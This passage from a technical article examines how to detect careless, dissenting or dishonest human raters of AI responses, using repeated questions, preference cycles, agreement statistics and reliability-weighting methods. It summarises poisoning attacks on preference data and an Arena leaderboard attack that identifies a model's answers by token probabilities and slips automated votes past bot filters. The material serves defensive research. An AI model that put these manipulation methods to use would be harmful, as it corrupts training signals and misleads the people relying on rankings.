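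Both figures are imperfect measures of self-contradiction. In 71 of the 136 PRISM conflicts, the two responses weren't identical, so the rater may have had a reason to score them differently. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In the same paper, a robustness check on a far wider pool of about 44,000 similar PRISM pairs gives 55%.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one researcher had judged one prompt more harmful than the other, for example because it asked how to win the trust of younger children. According to the breakdown in the appendix, in about 106 of the 240 conflicts the rater gave the clearly higher score to the prompt the researcher also considered worse, which shows good judgment rather than inconsistency.

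The three remaining pairs are a fairer test because the two requests in each pair asked for much the same thing in different words. For these requests, 16.7% of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

The most direct evidence is a set of 44 repeats in PRISM, in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt twice, with results 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

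| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | 36.5 points | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misread the response or the task | 4 | 31.0 points | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
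| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

These categories would be very useful for diagnosis if they were reliable, because they would separate ordinary carelessness (a misreading) from an honest person's response to a close call (a constructed preference). But the researchers assigned the categories themselves, by reading each case and deciding whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for the categories, although it follows largely from how they sorted the cases. They don't report checking whether a second person would have sorted the cases the same way.

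The scores don't distinguish the three main categories, whose average gaps are all between 31 and 37 points. A person who clicked carelessly on the greeting would leave the same data as one who had no opinion about it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking. They also can't say how common such instability is, because they examined only repeats with a gap of 15 points or more. But they report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation.

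A rater's scores can change without their preference changing. A rater who scores two responses 80 and 60 in the morning, then 60 and 40 in the afternoon, has lowered both by 20 points but still prefers the first.

### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Removing inconsistent raters can shift the average judgment, which would stay about the same if inconsistency were pure noise. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and that a rater's inconsistency correlated with their average harm score at −0.65. In simulated five-rater panels, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

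This analysis, however, measures consistency without repeated questions. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary in random selections of that person's scores. A rater who distinguishes between a worried question about self-injury and a request for instructions will have more varied scores on that theme, and a lower average, than one who gives 95 to anything that mentions self-injury. The second rater will look very consistent and very strict. Discerning raters may therefore be rated as inconsistent along with noisy ones, which would produce the same correlation.

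It is also unclear how many of the verdict changes are due to the filter. In the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only inconsistent raters did. Any panel of five will sometimes disagree with the full group on a close case, and a comparison with a random half of the raters would show how often. The paper does not settle whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

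In the same analysis, raters' average inconsistency varied smoothly, with no separate group of bad raters, and demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. Topic explained about four and a half times as much of it as the rater did. If the same is true of repeated pairs, a rater given the hardest topics could look worse than a careless colleague given easy ones, and any cut-off between good and bad raters would be somewhat arbitrary. Giving every rater the same repeats, or at least the same mix of topics, avoids the first problem.

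### How many repeats, and in what order

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't answer from memory. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

Twenty repeated questions can reveal a serious problem but don't justify dismissing anyone. Suppose careful raters match their earlier answers on 90% of repeats and careless ones on 70%, and the developer sets a pass mark of 17 out of 20. About 13% of careful raters would fail and 11% of careless raters would pass.

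When a question is repeated, the two responses should swap positions. A rater who always clicks the left-hand button will then choose a different response the second time, instead of appearing consistent. Swapping may also catch some of the raters who pass their work to a chatbot. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to choose between AI-generated graphic designs, then swapped the images and asked again. The models chose the same design in only 13% to 56% of cases. These were fairly small models doing a hard visual task, and the best current models are probably more consistent.

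The direction of the changes can also be informative. A rater who answers at random should switch to the shorter response about as often as to the longer one. If most changes from morning to evening favour the shorter response, fatigue is probably shifting the rater's judgment as well as adding noise.

Paying raters for consistency is risky. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company could tie a bonus to the self-consistency rate, but they model a rater who isn't reading as flipping a coin. A rater who knows about the bonus can do better by always choosing the longer response, which takes a second per pair and gives the same answer on every repeat.

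### Counting preference cycles

Repeating questions requires extra labels, but when a rater has compared at least three responses to the same prompt, the developer can look for preference cycles in the labels it already has. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, recommends checking for cycles partly because repeating pairs lengthens the job, which makes raters tired and careless.

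Suppose a rater's true ranking is A, then B, then C, and the rater gets each of the three comparisons right with probability p, independently of the others. Three labels can form eight patterns, and only two of them are cycles. In one, the rater is right about A and B and about B and C but wrong about A and C, which has probability p × p × (1 − p). In the other, the rater is wrong about the first two and right about the last, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. Adding them gives

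P(cycle) = p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

A guesser has p = 0.5 and produces a cycle in 25% of triples. The careless rater has p = 0.7 on clear pairs and produces a cycle in 21% of them. The careful rater never produces a cycle, and neither does the inverter, who has p = 0 and so consistently follows the reverse ranking.

The result is symmetrical, so p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 give the same cycle rate, which therefore can't show whether a rater is mostly right or mostly wrong. The rate also has a narrow range, so distinguishing the careless rater from a guesser would take several hundred independent triples. Errors aren't equally likely on every pair either, since A and C are usually further apart than A and B or B and C. A rater who is right 70% of the time on the two closer pairs and 90% of the time on A against C produces a cycle in only 13% of triples.

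With more responses there is a shortcut, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940. They called a cycle of three a circular triad. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with a wins is the top of a(a − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting these from the total leaves the cycles. If a rater has compared every pair among n responses, then

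number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of a(a − 1)/2 over all the responses

If four responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, there are 4 − (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0 cycles. If they have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2 cycles.

Ten responses give 45 pairs to compare and 120 triples that could form cycles. A guesser produces 30 cycles on average, usually between 20 and 40. The careless rater averages 25, and a careful rater, who is right 95% of the time, averages about 6. The 45 labels are therefore enough to distinguish careless raters from careful ones, but not from guessers.

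Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, which is too few to form a cycle. An Arena voter who prefers model X to Y on one prompt, Y to Z on another and Z to X on a third hasn't been inconsistent, because the models may have different strengths.

### Separating slips from real cycles

A cycle may be accidental, or the rater's true preferences may be circular. Psychologists who study decisions distinguish the two with the *true-and-error model*, which uses both cycles and repeated questions. It assumes that a person has one true preference for each pair and reports the opposite with probability e. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* lists lapses of attention, misreading and pressing the wrong button as sources of such errors. The model also assumes that errors are independent and that preferences don't change over short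 periods.

If a rater with error rate e sees the same pair twice within a short time, their answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so developers can estimate e from the repeats. For example, if answers differ on 18% of repeats, the error rate is 10%. A rater with a consistent ranking and error rate e produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% of triples in this example and always half the disagreement rate on repeats. As a rough check, when error rates are similar across pairs, a cycle rate well above half the disagreement rate suggests something other than slips.

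Repeating all three comparisons more clearly separates random error from cyclic preferences. With a 10% error rate per comparison, a person with a consistent ranking produces the same cycle twice in a row about 0.7% of the time, while a person whose true preferences are cyclic does so about 53% of the time.

*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) applied the method to choices that an earlier study had designed to provoke cycles. Each participant faced every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most of the 22 participants had consistent rankings, but seven showed signs of real cycles at least some of the time. So real cycles exist, but they seem uncommon even in choices designed to provoke them.

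Raters won't read the same two long AI responses 60 times, but a developer could show each rater a few dozen triples of responses twice and pool that rater's results across the triples. The main danger is that raters will remember their first answers. They will then repeat their mistakes as well as their real preferences, which makes the error rate look too low and accidental cycles look real.

### How common cycles are in practice

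In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 pages each, and at least three workers judged every pair. After combining the votes, they found cycles in 4% of triples, ranging from none to 9% depending on the query. An earlier experiment they cite found about 1% among six trained judges.

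The 4% comes from the crowd's combined votes, not from individual workers. Combining votes hides noise: one careless rater produces cycles in 21% of triples, but the majority vote of three such raters produces them in 17%. Test questions had also already screened out the worst workers.

When Hui and Berberich let raters mark two pages as equally relevant, only 75% of triples were consistent, and only 32% of those with at least two ties. Raters may see no difference between A and B or between B and C but still notice one between A and C, which isn't really a mistake. Allowing ties also lowers the share of triples in which a guesser would be consistent, from 75% to 48% by Amidei's count. Consistency rates from forced choices therefore aren't comparable with rates from choices that allow ties.

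Zhu and colleagues report no cycles within individual designers' judgments of AI-generated designs. Ten professionals, paid about $90 an hour, ranked four designs at a time by comparing them in pairs. Five designers judged each of 80 prompts for each of nine criteria, which gives 3,600 rankings and 14,400 triples. Even raters who were right 99% of the time should have produced over a hundred cycles. However, Zhu and colleagues say that designers continued "until their ranking was settled", so the procedure may have removed or prevented cycles. Amidei describes software that would prevent them by skipping any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones, which reduces the number of labels needed but also removes evidence of carelessness.

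Published cycle rates for individual people comparing AI-written text are hard to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested AI judges of long answers for cycles, rather than people. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that AI judges produce cycles under certain conditions, much as people do. A rater who passes the work to a chatbot may therefore also produce cycles, so the cycle rate alone is unlikely to expose them.

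### Cycles without carelessness

Honest trade-offs can create cycles. Suppose a rater cares equally about accuracy, clarity and warmth, and prefers whichever response is better on two of the three. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for warmth, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *ELSPR* explains some of the cycles that AI judges produce this way, and notes that nearly equal responses also cause them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed hundreds of cycles from existing ratings of AI responses by switching between qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Real ratings therefore contain the conflicting rankings needed for such cycles, but this doesn't show how often raters combine them into a cycle.

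Amidei considers the test less suitable for vague criteria such as overall quality, because raters may apply a different standard to each pair. Most preference labelling uses such criteria. Repeating the triple helps, since a rater with a stable trade-off should reproduce the cycle, while a careless one rarely will.

Pooling votes from consistent raters can also produce cycles. If three raters rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, each is consistent, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when raters' rankings are random, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. A developer should therefore count cycles separately for each rater before blaming any of them.

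Zhu and colleagues use pooled cycles to study why their designers disagreed. The majority preferences contained a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. They conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and didn't belong to factions, since factions with incompatible tastes should produce more cycles than chance. That is true of some factions, including the three raters above. But if five designers split into two camps, each with its own fixed ranking, the larger camp wins every comparison and no cycle appears, so a low rate of pooled cycles doesn't rule out a two-camp split, the simplest kind.

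### Raters who pass both tests

The next table shows the results both tests should give if the pairs are clear and raters have settled opinions. The developer places the responses in each pair on the left or right at random, then swaps them when showing the pair a second time.

| Rater | Repeats that match | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 100% | 0% |
| Careless rater (η = 0.4) | 58% to 70% | 21% |
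| Pure guesser | 50% | 25% |
| Rater who always clicks left | 0% | 25% |
| Rater who always picks the longer response | 100% | 0% |
| Dissenter | 100% | 0% |
| Steering rater | 100% | 0% |
| Inverter | 100% | 0% |
| Targeted attacker | 100% | 0% |

Both tests detect random errors without penalising raters for holding minority views, so they complement gold questions, which can fail many such raters. But they can't detect a liar with a fixed aim, whose answers are as consistent as an honest rater's. Raters who reverse every preference, for example, get perfect results on both tests, though gold questions catch them.

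Ghafouri and colleagues point out a similar limit for honest raters. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will answer consistently, but the developer will have measured two different things.

A voter who lies on only some comparisons can still contradict themselves. Suppose a voter wants response F to win and worries that R will beat it, but truly ranks R first, a third response T second and F last. If the voter lies only when comparing R with F, their labels put F above R, R above T and T above F, which is a cycle. This cycle will reappear every time the questions are repeated, unlike one caused by carelessness, though an honest trade-off could produce the same pattern. The voter can avoid the cycle by also ranking R below T.

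## Agreement between raters: carelessness, honest dissent and inverted labels

A rater who reverses every preference still gives labels that are consistent with one another, so the reversal can be detected only by comparing those labels with other people's judgments. Researchers usually have several raters judge the same pairs and count how often their labels match, which they call *inter-annotator agreement*.

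### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. Two people flipping coins reach 50%, so the raw figure looks better than it is. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when raters agree less often than they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label.

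Suppose Ana and Ben compare answers from a new model and an old one on 100 prompts:

| | Ben prefers the new model | Ben prefers the old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers the new model | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Ana prefers the old model | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 70 of the 100 prompts. But if each had chosen the new model on a random 80% of prompts, they would have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. Both raters like the new model, but their choices show little sign that they noticed the same things in particular answers.

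If the developer instead records the same choices as "left" and "right", with the responses placed at random, each rater chooses left about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.4. Both kappas are correct. The first measures agreement about individual prompts beyond what a shared preference for the new model would produce, and the second measures agreement beyond coin-flipping. Published kappas are hard to compare without knowing which one the researchers calculated. The rest of this section uses left and right, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one.

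*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters, and weighted versions count a strong disagreement as worse than a slight one.

### A cut-off that removes the wrong people

On clear pairs, the imaginary raters would agree with the careful rater as follows:

| Rater | Agreement with the careful rater | Kappa | Result of a cut-off at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacker | at least 95% | at least 0.9 | stays |
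| Steering rater | at least 90% | at least 0.8 | stays |
| Dissenter | 80% | 0.6 | removed |
| Careless rater (η = 0.4) | 70% | 0.4 | removed |
| Pure guesser | 50% | 0 | removed |
| Inverter | 0% | −1 | removed |

A cut-off at 85% agreement removes the honest dissenter but keeps both the attacker and the steering rater. Lowering it to 75% keeps this dissenter but would still remove one who holds a minority view on 35% of pairs. That person would agree with the majority less often than the careless rater does.

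In practice, developers don't have a perfectly careful rater to compare people with, so they compare raters with one another. If two raters make independent errors on clear pairs, the kappa between them is the product of their kappas in the table. Two careless raters therefore have a kappa of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which means they agree on 58% of pairs. A careful rater among careless colleagues agrees with each of them only 70% of the time and also fails the cut-off, so a rater's low agreement can result from the colleagues' errors.

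The product rule fails when raters share errors. Two dissenters with the same minority view agree with each other on every pair. A developer who looks only at each person's average agreement with the crowd will miss this. But close agreement within a small group can also come from coordination.

### Auditing raters against an expert

An expert is a better standard of comparison than another rater of unknown quality. Liu and colleagues call the expert audit described earlier the natural default for quality control, and show why it works poorly for preferences. In their model

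P(rater and expert agree) = (1 + c̄ × η) / 2

where c̄ is the average introduced with the self-consistency test. It is close to 1 when careful raters and the expert have the same firm preferences, and close to 0 when most pairs are close.

If every pair is clear, c̄ is 1, so a fully committed rater matches the expert every time and the careless rater matches on 70% of pairs. Seven audited labels are enough for a useful test, since the careless rater matches all seven only 8% of the time. If c̄ is 0.16, as in the earlier example with a 70:30 split on every pair, the committed rater matches on 58% of pairs and the careless one on 53%. Telling them apart with a 10% risk of each kind of error then takes about 700 audited labels.

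A better test could use each pair's difficulty instead of only counting matches. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a lower limit on the errors of any test, even one that used the exact share of careful raters who would choose each response. They took these shares from four public datasets or estimated them with reward models. In the three datasets where most pairs are close, distinguishing a fully committed rater from a less committed one still took 100 to 500 audited labels. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs are clear.

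A weekly audit of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week would mean redoing a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay for this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

Dissent is also hard to distinguish from carelessness, because the audit measures only the product c̄ × η. A fully committed rater whose tastes give c̄ = 0.08 matches the expert on 54% of pairs, and so does a rater with c̄ = 0.16 who flips a coin on half of them. Auditing more labels can't separate the two unless the developer knows the rater's c̄. A second expert with different tastes might help, because the dissenter should agree noticeably more with one expert than with the other, whereas the half-careless rater should agree weakly with anyone whose tastes are typical.

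### Why raters disagree

If most disagreement came from carelessness, agreement would be a reasonable measure of quality despite these problems. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the sources of disagreement in two datasets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the difference in scores.

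A pair of responses counts as *diverging* if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one response significantly better while others found the other significantly better.

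The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes of disagreement. Three of them applied the list independently to 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have more than one cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
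| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influence over 75% of disagreements between raters, and that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes.

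The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The list describes differences between responses and has no entry for a rater who wasn't paying attention. "Errors" means mistakes in a response, which one rater may have spotted and another missed. If a rater chooses at random between a long response and a short one, a researcher reading the pair afterwards will reasonably attribute the disagreement to length. Carelessness could also produce much of the disagreement. If four raters each get one clear pair in twenty wrong, they will not be unanimous on about 19% of clear pairs. The study shows that most disagreements have a plausible honest explanation, which is still a strong reason not to treat them all as errors.

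Developers often treat pairs that divide raters as noise. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively on these pairs as on pairs with high agreement, even when the training data included every rater's label. They found that a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, instead of a single score, was better at identifying which pairs would divide people.

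*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into three parts. One comes from the item, because an ambiguous item confuses everybody. Another comes from a stable trait of the rater, such as a lack of medical knowledge. The third is situational, such as temporary tiredness. An agreement rate mixes all three, so to separate them the developer needs several raters on the same pairs and some repeats by the same rater. Problems that recur when different raters label the same pair suggest that the pair is difficult, while problems that recur when the same rater labels on different occasions suggest a stable tendency in that rater.

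The data can't show whether the stable part of the disagreement is bias or dissent. Chew and colleagues address this with two versions of their model, one in which each item has a single true label and one in which each rater has their own. They propose a way to check which version better describes a given task, and demonstrate it on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Preferences between AI responses are presumably closer to the second version, at least for tone and length.

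### Poor agreement among committed raters

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that random votes can change the rankings on a public leaderboard. They took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, treated the resulting ranking of 64 models as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

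Random votes favour no model, so these moves were mostly luck. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, and models in the middle of the table were close together. More votes would have reduced the effect of random voting, but not of voting deliberately for one model. When 10% of the votes went to a chosen model, Llama-2-7b-chat climbed from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th. More votes in the same proportion would have made these gains more certain.

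To cast such votes, an attacker has to recognise which anonymous answer came from the favoured model. Zhao and colleagues did this by checking the probability the model assigned to each word of an answer, which caught at least 91% of its responses and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models'. They also submitted automated votes to the live site to show that its bot filters would let them through, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

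Zhao and colleagues tested whether it was feasible to defend against bad votes by discarding voters who disagree with everyone else. They recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students compared answers to open-ended prompts, such as how to improve the education system, and judged qualities such as reasoning and organisation separately. Agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa between −0.12 and 0.27, and below 0.12 in 17 of the 20 combinations of models and qualities.

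Two raters would produce a kappa of 0.1 on clear pairs if each flipped a coin on about two thirds of them, but these students were not answering at random. On prompts like these, then, agreement hardly distinguishes dedicated raters from people who are barely reading, and a filter strict enough to remove the careless raters would also remove the dedicated ones. The sample is only four people, but the result fits with the low kappas in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

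Zhao and colleagues add that attackers can avoid notice by choosing open-ended prompts on which no vote looks odd. They suggest comparing the model rankings implied by voters' whole histories, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. That would help against apathetic voters with long histories, though someone with an unusual but sincere view of a model would still stand out.

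### Estimating reliability and the answers together

So far every rater has counted equally, both in votes and as a standard for judging other raters. Weighting raters by quality would be better, but that seems to require knowing the right answers to measure their quality and knowing which raters to trust to find those answers.

In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the correct answers and each rater's error rates together. It starts with a rough guess at every answer, for instance by majority vote. It then compares each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of error. Next it re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who did well, and it repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure *expectation–maximisation*, or EM.

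When there are two possible labels and a rater is right with probability a on both, the correct weight for their vote is the natural logarithm of a / (1 − a). A rater with 95% accuracy gets a weight of 2.94 and a rater with 70% accuracy gets 0.85, so one rater at 95% outvotes three at 70% who all disagree with them (2.94 against 2.54). A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote for B counts as evidence for A.

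*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid-Skene method with majority voting in two constructed cases. In the first, a few experts work among many people who answer at random. Majority voting does badly because the random answers outnumber the experts' answers, while the Dawid-Skene method identifies the experts and relies on their answers. In the second, each rater is expert in only one of two types of item. The Dawid-Skene method gives most of the weight to specialists in one type and mislabels items of the other, so majority voting does better. The second case is relevant to preference feedback because a dissenter or a selective liar also behaves differently on different types of pair.

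Later researchers adapted the approach to comparisons, to recover a ranking instead of separate answers. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds one number β (beta) per rater to the Bradley-Terry model. With probability β the rater reports a judgment drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise one drawn from the reversed ranking. Setting β = (1 + η)/2 gives exactly the formula for the commitment level, so the careless rater has β = 0.7. An inverter has β = 0, which corresponds to no commitment level.

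The main alternative multiplies the gap in scores by a number α (alpha) for each rater:

P(rater chooses A) = σ(α × ΔR)

Here ΔR is the score of A minus the score of B, and σ (sigma) is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). With α = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With α = 0, the rater chooses A half the time whatever the gap in scores, and with α = −1, they choose the lower-scored option more often than not. The number α is a *signed reliability*.

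The two formulas describe slightly different raters. A rater with β = 0.7 and one with α = 0.4 both choose A about 60% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 5, the first still chooses A only 70% of the time, because they choose at random on most pairs, even easy ones, while the second chooses it 88% of the time. A low positive α therefore suits someone who reads the responses but misses subtle differences, and a fairly low β suits someone who often doesn't read them. Comparing how well the formulas fit on pairs with a large gap could help distinguish a lack of expertise from a lack of effort.

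Some models exclude negative values. Cai and Li's method for chatbot users also uses EM, but it restricts η to between 0 and 1, so a user who reversed every preference would look like one clicking at random.

### How a signed reliability finds its level

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) use the α formula in a method called TriTrust. They developed it for training simulated robots, where a rater compares two sequences of movement, but the mathematics is the same for comparing two written responses. TriTrust fits the reward model R and every rater's α at the same time, and raters need not have judged the same pairs.

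Training reduces a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the label that a rater chose. For one label, the slope of the loss with respect to that rater's α is

(σ(α × ΔR) − y) × ΔR

where y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. Training moves α against the slope, so a negative slope raises α and a positive slope lowers it. Suppose the reward model currently scores A two points above B:

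| Rater's choice | Slope when α = 0 | Slope when α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.00 (α rises) | −0.54 (α rises) |
| B | +1.00 (α falls) | +1.46 (α falls) |
| A and B equally often, on average | 0 (no push) | +0.46 (α falls) |

A reliable rater mostly chooses A, so their α rises above zero until the predicted rate of choosing A matches the actual rate. For example, a rater who chooses A 88% of the time settles at α = 1, because σ(2) is 0.88. An inverter mostly chooses B, so their α falls below zero until the predicted rate matches theirs. A guesser's choices don't move α on average when it is at zero, and if chance has raised it to 0.5, they lower it on average. On a close pair, ΔR is near zero, so the rater's choice barely moves α.

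If a rater never contradicted the ranking, their α would keep rising indefinitely. Hosseini and colleagues prevent this by squashing the values and dividing them all by the largest, which keeps every α between −1 and 1.

This account treats the reward model as fixed, but in practice it is learning from the same labels, and an early mistake about the ranking can make honest raters look dishonest. Hosseini and colleagues tested how often this happens in simulations where they knew the true ranking. Each of four simulated raters labelled 256 pairs, and no two raters saw the same pair. The table shows the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward ended up pointing the right way:

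| Simulated raters | Reward model starts with equal scores | Reward model starts with large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guesser | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverter | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverters | 0% | 62.5% |

With equal starting scores and equal trust, the first training step is close to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so the larger camp prevails. Raters who agree with that camp gain trust, which increases their influence. In the runs with one inverter, the reliable raters' trust averaged about 0.84 and the inverter's about −0.84. In the other honest-majority runs, the guesser's trust ended near zero. If the model starts with large random scores, those scores already rank the options before any votes are used, and raters who happen to agree with that ranking gain trust instead.

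The researchers then tried all 66 ways of dividing ten raters into reliable raters, guessers and inverters. Starting from equal scores, TriTrust found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered inverters. At a tie it did about as well as chance, and when inverters were more numerous it learned the reversed ranking. Guessers made little difference except near a tie. The method therefore needs more reliable raters than inverters, but reliable raters don't have to be a majority of the whole crowd.

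In these experiments each rater follows the formula that TriTrust fits, with only α unknown, so its success is unsurprising. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using EM to fit the same formula to labels from real crowds. In one dataset, 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the true ages were known. The method put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The gain was larger in a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages (69.6% against 68.0%), where Crowd-BT did slightly better still at 70.0%.

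These gains are small, partly because the creators of the age dataset had already used gold questions to remove bad workers. Shejole and colleagues therefore added artificial bad workers who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen or inverted their labels, and also tested a mixture of all three. As the artificial workers' share rose to 44% of the workforce, the methods with a signed reliability declined least, while the plain Bradley-Terry model became substantially worse. Estimating reliability is therefore a sensible precaution with a crowd that is already good, and valuable with a bad one. But questions about age and reading level have correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to sincere raters with different tastes.

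*am-ELO* (2025) estimates rater ability on leaderboards like Arena's and treats voters with negative ability as anomalous, meaning they may be voting inconsistently or arbitrarily. But a voter who clicks at random has a true ability of zero, so about half of such voters will get a negative estimate by chance. Only an estimate well below zero, from someone with many votes, suggests that the voter's labels are systematically reversed.

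### Which camp is honest?

Suppose three raters label the same clear pairs. The first and second agree on 70% of them, the first and third on none, and the second and third on 30%. One explanation is that the first rater is careful, the second is careless with η = 0.4, and the third is an inverter.

Another explanation is that only the third rater is honest. The first then inverts their labels, and the second flips a coin on 60% of pairs and reverses their judgment on the rest. This predicts the same agreement rates, because changing the sign of every rater's reliability leaves the product of any two raters' reliabilities unchanged. Even ten thousand more labels from these three people would not distinguish the two explanations.

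TriTrust has the same symmetry. Its formula depends only on α × ΔR, so reversing the sign of every α and of the reward model's scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, this reversal is the only important ambiguity left once the scale of α is fixed. A language model trained on the reversed reward would learn to produce the responses that honest raters liked least.

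The labels alone can't settle this, so most methods assume an honest majority. TriTrust builds that assumption into its starting point. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which also learns rewards from crowds, assumes that at least 51% of raters share one understanding of what they want. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows attackers to label in any way, but assumes they can't see the honest raters' answers. It also requires the honest raters to beat chance and make independent errors, and it needs more than four of them when there are two possible labels.

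It is usually safe to assume that most raters on a paid team are honest, although an interface that swapped the two buttons would reverse everyone's labels at once. The assumption is less safe on a narrow topic, because five attackers among a hundred raters could easily supply most of the votes on a subject that few others ask about, especially on a platform where people write their own prompts.

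*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) points out that pooling raters' votes makes the labels less accurate when most raters are hostile. If each label has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong 65% of the time and the majority of eleven about 75% of the time.

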